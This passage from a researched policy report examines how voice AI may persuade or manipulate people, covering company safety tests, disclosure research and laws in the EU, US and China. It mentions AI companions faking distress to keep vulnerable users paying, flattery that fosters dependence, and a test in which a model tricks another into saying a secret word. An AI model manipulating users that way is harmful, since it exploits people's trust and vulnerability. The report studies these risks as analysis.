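Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework for severe risks. But it doesn't necessarily test each voice model for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the safety report on a voice model released in March, relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google reasons that if the more capable Pro model didn't reach any of its warning levels, the voice model is unlikely to.

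This reasoning is sound for weapons, where a model that knows less is unlikely to help more. It is weaker for manipulation, because a less capable model could have a more appealing voice. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, the less capable model will probably still be less persuasive overall. But testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in text can't measure how much a voice adds.

The March report lists general content policies, on subjects such as hate speech and the promotion of suicide, but gives no score for emotional reliance or persuasion. It compares how well voice models from several companies reason about audio. On one benchmark, Google's model scored 95.9 per cent, xAI's 92.9 and Amazon's 86.6. A similar comparison of emotional reliance would be more useful to a parent choosing an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety reports, lists a newer report for Gemini 3.8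 Audio from September 2026.

Google has also tested letting people adjust Gemini's energy, warmth, formality and speaking speed, according to *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026). Someone who finds a cheerful assistant manipulative could turn the warmth down. But lonely people might turn it up, so those most at risk of emotional reliance could end up with the warmest voices.

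xAI has tested manipulation in text, with no human participants. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), its model played a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. That is a weak basis for the conclusion. A model could be bad at this game and still be good at finding the facts that change a person's mind.

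xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has sections on self-harm and on sycophancy but none on manipulation. Both reports cover models that produce text, so they say little about Grok's spoken companions. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts registered to teenagers and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable". It included the companions in its tests, but it also criticized Grok's age checks and content moderation, so the rating doesn't isolate the effect of a voice or a face.

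### A test of what the voice adds

A better test would have people talk to the same model with different kinds of output. The developer version of OpenAI's GPT-Live supplies its replies as both text and sound, so everyone could speak to the model while only some heard it. One group would read the replies without sound, another would hear them in a flat voice, and a third would hear them in an expressive voice. A control group would talk with the model about something unrelated.

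Everyone would speak aloud, so differences between the groups could not come from the effort of typing or the greater length of spoken messages. The experimenters could set the tone with written instructions, but these might also change the model's words, so they should compare the transcripts and have separate listeners confirm that one voice sounds warmer.

Participants could receive a £20 bonus and choose to take it immediately or lock it away for a month for an extra £2. The AI would recommend locking it away.

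| Outcome | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Agreement, from 0 to 100, that locking money away is a good idea | Before, straight after and a month later |
| Compliance | Whether people lock away the £20 | Straight after |
| Trust | Whether people check a figure that the AI has misquoted | During the conversation |

The researchers would tell people about the wrong figure before their final choice about the money. They should also ask them how persuasive and trustworthy the AI seemed, to see whether these ratings predict what people do.

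The test would have 1,900 people in each of the four groups. The total of 7,600 is about a tenth of the number in the largest text experiment. The test could detect a one-point difference in agreement if people's first ratings strongly predicted their later ones. It could also detect a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in the share of people who locked their money away. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live's voice, so 3,800 ten-minute conversations in the two voice groups would cost about $1,900, plus the background model. Participants' pay and bonuses would cost far more.

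Emotional reliance needs a separate trial lasting months. Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, it should measure reliance before people use their assigned voice, and its main results should not be adjusted for time spent talking. It would also have to be large enough to detect serious reliance in a small minority. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent of users would take about 7,700 people per group.

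A company with millions of voice users could recruit that many volunteers. It could give half of them a less expressive voice than usual and the rest the usual one, so that no one is exposed to extra risk. Google could similarly randomize the starting level of warmth and let people change it.

Whoever runs these trials should publish the number of participants and the uncertainty of each result, both of which OpenAI's report on GPT-Live omits. Before testing its next voice model, OpenAI should also say how large an effect would lead it to change the default voice. It set its persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o before testing that model.

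## Disclosure, legal limits and less human-like design

OpenAI decides for itself whether to test how persuasive its voices are, but a law can bind every company. Lawmakers have most often chosen to require disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure corrects the mistaken belief that the speaker is human, and it may prompt people to wonder what the speaker's owner wants from them. It doesn't change the AI's arguments or tone of voice.

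### What a label changes

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested disclosure on written messages about public policies. Some people saw a label saying an AI had written the message, some saw one saying a human had, and others saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it. But the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it.

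A label might have more effect on speech than on text, because a friendly voice gives a stronger impression that the speaker is human, which the label could correct. The political phone calls in *The Sound of Persuasion* can't show whether this is true, because everyone knew the caller would be an AI and there was no uninformed group for comparison.

Disclosure can also affect whether people approve of an attempt to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with their position. The descriptions varied in whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to people, and in whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table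 shows how much each change in the description shifted average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
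| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Every difference below the first row is statistically significant. People disliked the idea of AI outreach and thought less of the organization behind it, but they were about as willing to take part as they were with a human. With samples this large, a true fall in willingness of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

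That seems to contradict the sales calls in which an opening disclosure cut purchases by about 80 per cent. One difference is that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants only imagined a conversation, and someone who says they would talk to a chatbot may still hang up on one. The researchers also point out that willingness to talk was already low because the campaign disagreed with participants on an issue they cared about. It could still fall, though, since UK participants were significantly less willing when the conversation was meant to persuade them.

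Nobody in this study heard or read any arguments, so it provides no evidence about persuasion. Together with the labeling experiment, it suggests that an AI that identifies itself loses goodwill but keeps most of its influence over people who go on listening. That loss might discourage a bank from using AI callers, but it would not protect a customer who stays on the line from the AI's influence.

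Disclosure may even help an AI reach some people. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward than arguing with a person. Each extra point on a seven-point avoidance scale shifted willingness by 0.15 points in the AI's favor. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

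### Users who already know

Someone who opens ChatGPT and taps the Voice button knows that an AI will answer, so an AI label can only remind them. If the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, the reminder doesn't make those facts any weaker. It also doesn't stop human-like speech from having an effect. The Chinese truck drivers responded more often to a bot that said "um", whether or not it had identified itself as a bot.

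People can also become attached to something they know is a machine. Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and those who had personal conversations with it still became more likely to want to confide in an AI.

A label would be more useful if it revealed what the AI was trying to achieve. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, the aim of persuading increased the perceived threat to people's freedom roughly three to five times as much as the use of AI did. The study also cites older research in which warnings of persuasive intent made messages less persuasive. The saver would have more reason to check the advice if the label said "The bank that runs me earns more if you lock your money away" rather than just "I'm an AI."

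### What the laws cover

Some laws apply to an AI whatever form it takes, while others depend on whether it speaks, infers emotions or offers companionship.

| Rule | In effect since | Systems covered | Does it single out voice, emotion or a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Any AI system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1): AI notice | 2 August 2026 | Any AI that interacts directly with people | No, though the guidance covers spoken notices |
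| EU AI Act, Article 50(3): emotion notice | 2 August 2026 | Systems that infer emotions from biometric data | Emotion, including emotion in a voice |
| US ruling on robocalls | 8 February 2024 | Calls with an artificial voice | Voice |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Emotional relationships, in any format |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Human-like services with continuing emotional interaction | Emotional interaction, in any format |

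Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on undue influence. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behavior. The prohibition applies only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include loneliness.

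A warm voice that persuades a few more people in a hundred to open a savings account would almost certainly not meet this standard, but a companion that faked distress to keep a vulnerable user paying might meet it. Even then, a regulator would have to show that people would have chosen differently without the manipulation, which is hard to do from one customer's transcript. A company's own randomized tests of different voices could provide that evidence.

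Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI that interacts with people so that those people know it is an AI. Earlier in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but the amendment did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

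The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to voice assistants, avatars, humanoid robots and robotic pets. They recommend that a voice assistant say at the start that it is an AI. A distinctive tone or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough by itself. One notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary when an AI gives financial advice, talks to someone in distress or acts as a companion.

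The guidelines also say that AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate for someone, should disclose whom they act for. This disclosure is closer to what would help people judge an AI's motives.

A company doesn't have to give notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. According to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a robotic voice or visible mechanical parts can make this obvious. A home assistant may not need a notice, but a very lifelike robotic pet does. The exemption gives companies a small incentive to make their machines less lifelike, though most would probably prefer to add a notice.

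Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act is the EU duty most relevant to an AI that adapts to its listener's mood. A business must tell people if it uses a system to infer their emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of their voice. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that telling them doesn't necessarily make the practice legal, because the Act also restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The older type of voice system, in which a separate program labels the caller "angry", fits the description in Article 50(3) well. It is less clear how the duty applies to a single network that softens its voice in response to an angry caller without producing a label.

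In the US, robocalls that use AI-generated voices require the recipient's prior consent unless an exemption applies. The FCC, the communications regulator, ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Its announcement (FCC, 2024) described the ruling more broadly, saying it made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial* (2024) notes that the ruling doesn't ban AI or require consent for using it to write text.

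Telemarketers need the consent in writing, and the rule still applies if a live agent controls the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The ruling is less secure since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, because federal district courts no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the law. The ruling also targets unwanted calls rather than persuasion, so once the saver has agreed to calls from a bank, it doesn't limit how warm or insistent the voice can be.

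California's Senate Bill 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say clearly that it is an AI. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A voice alone doesn't bring a product under the law, which exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor say things likely to provoke an emotional response.

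China has the most detailed rules on emotional reliance. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. They exclude customer service and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. Companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Companies also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

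The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered. The power to suspend a service will probably matter more to a large company.

China is regulating avatars and robots partly through other rules. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe a draft regulation on "digital virtual humans" and a set of standards for humanoid robots that covers physical safety and responsibility. Physical safety standards don't address the awkwardness of refusing a robot's requests.

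### Voices that sound like machines

A label at the start of a call doesn't help someone who joins late or hears a short clip. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) proposes putting the disclosure into the sound itself by having all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies the voice by a steady low-frequency wave. With a wave of 30 cycles a second, a part of the voice at 200 cycles produces tones at 170 and 230. These tones don't fit the natural harmonics of speech, and they create the metallic buzz of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*.

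They suggest a frequency of 30 to 80 cycles a second and a strength of at least 20 per cent. The effect is cheap and works in real time, and listeners can recognize it in any language, even from a second of audio. They accept that scammers will ignore the rule, but expect most AI speech to come from large companies that could follow it.

This effect targets the same mistake as a spoken label, but continuously. It might also weaken social presence. Schneier and Raghavan offer audio samples but no experiment, and they leave it to the industry to find the best settings. They say the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand, but some readers disagreed in the comments. One with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to follow, another found it painful through headphones, and several thought it sounded like a bad connection. A few comments are weak evidence,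 but the industry would have to test for these problems.

Giving an AI a robotic voice might not make it much less persuasive, since Stern and colleagues found that even the synthetic speech of the 1990s persuaded people about as well as human speech. A ring modulator, which makes a voice sound robotic, could also leave people with less attention for spotting errors if it makes speech harder to follow.

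One reader suggested making the voice less expressive instead. This would target warmth, urgency and apparent affection, rather than the risk of people mistaking the AI for a human. The MIT and OpenAI trial came fairly close to testing it. People with the formal voice used ChatGPT slightly less than those with the engaging one, but they did not end up less dependent. The two voices also differed in personality, so the trial did not isolate the effect of tone.

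The evidence from selling suggests a more selective limit, such as banning flirtatious voices from sales calls. A flirtatious tone did worse than gentle or stern ones on real calls, so a ban would do little harm to honest sellers. None of the laws described here limits tone. Such a law would be hard to write, because the same soothing voice that suits a bedtime story could be manipulative in a request for money.

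### Reminders, breaks and a way out

Reminding users that the speaker is an AI is meant to correct a false belief, while reminding them to take a break is meant to limit use. China's measures require a prompt about time after every two hours of continuous use. California's interval for minors is three hours.

Few people would hear such a reminder. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day. If the saver talks to an assistant for an hour every evening, they will spend 365 hours a year with it and never hear a timed reminder. A weekly total would be a better trigger for this kind of use. When a company detects signs of excessive dependence, China's measures also require it to remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. That reminder could reach the saver, but only if the company can recognize dependence in conversations that each seem harmless.

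It's unclear whether reminders work even when people get them. The trials of ChatGPT and companion chatbots discussed earlier did not randomly vary the reminders. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. A spoken reminder is harder to ignore than a banner, but it is also more annoying and could interrupt someone at a painful moment. If Google's account of the Gavalas case is correct, repeated reminders did not prevent his death.

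A company could test reminders by giving some adult volunteers a prompt after 30 minutes, some after two hours and others none. The useful outcomes to measure would be how soon people stopped and how dependent they felt months later. Counting dismissals would show only that people had seen the prompt.

China also requires services to stop promptly when a user asks, by voice or any other means, and bars them from prolonging the conversation to keep the user there. The rule suits voice assistants particularly well, because people may find it rude to leave while someone is still talking. A regulator could check compliance by asking the service to stop and timing the response, without having to judge whether a voice is too warm. No one has tested whether the rule reduces reliance.

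### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated audio that lets software identify the audio later. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to supported audio from GPT-Live, in ChatGPT and in outside developers' products. Anyone can check a supported audio file with OpenAI's public tool, and companies can build the check into their own software.

The timing may reflect the AI Act. Since 2 August, Article 50(2) has required companies to mark synthetic audio so that machines can detect it. Systems already on the market, which would include GPT-Live, had until 2 December to comply.

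Watermarks could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, or a bank investigating a disputed call. They don't help someone in a live conversation, who can't hear the mark and has no reason to upload the call to check for it. The Commission therefore says that machine-readable marks alone don't satisfy the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Even an audible mark would add little for ChatGPT users, who already know this.

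OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how well the watermark survives a telephone line, compression or re-recording through a loudspeaker. A missing watermark doesn't mean a voice is human, since the audio could come from a system that doesn't use one. Someone who took its absence as proof of a human voice could be easier to deceive than someone who had never checked. A parent who hears a child's cloned voice pleading for help is also unlikely to stop and check for a watermark.

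### What restraint would cost

For some people, voice is the only practical way to use an AI. A person who can't read needs answers aloud, and one who can neither read nor type needs speech in both directions. A blind person may be able to use a screen reader instead, and someone who can't use their hands may be able to dictate. OpenAI says people also use voice for hands-free help, practicing languages and telling bedtime stories. Restricting voice because it might make an AI a point or two more persuasive would hurt people who depend on it much more than people who can easily switch to text.

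The remedies would burden such users to very different degrees. "This is an AI-powered assistant" takes about two seconds to say, and a watermark should take no effort from the listener. A ring modulator would affect every word and be hardest on people with hearing loss. It could also affect people who have lost their voice and speak through a synthetic one. If listeners learned that a buzz means "machine", these people would need an exemption so that they weren't mistaken for machines.

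A voice can be comfortable to talk to without passing for human. In Girard and colleagues' customer-service experiment, people liked talking to one synthetic voice about as much as to actors, though it sounded less human. A company could use a clear, pleasant voice that is recognizably artificial. This would keep most of what makes voice useful, and it seems a better starting point than distorting a human-sounding voice until people dislike it.

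The possible benefit to lonely users is harder to weigh. If a voice seems more human to them than to other users, it could comfort them more but also be more likely to make them dependent. The trials of companion chatbots and of ChatGPT's voices found no clear effect on loneliness, but the averages could hide large benefits for a few people and harm to others.

China's measures are meant to allow for both possibilities. They encourage companies to develop companionship for elderly people but forbid them from aiming to replace human contact. An assistant could respect that limit without sounding any less warm, for instance by asking the saver whether it's a good evening to phone the sister.
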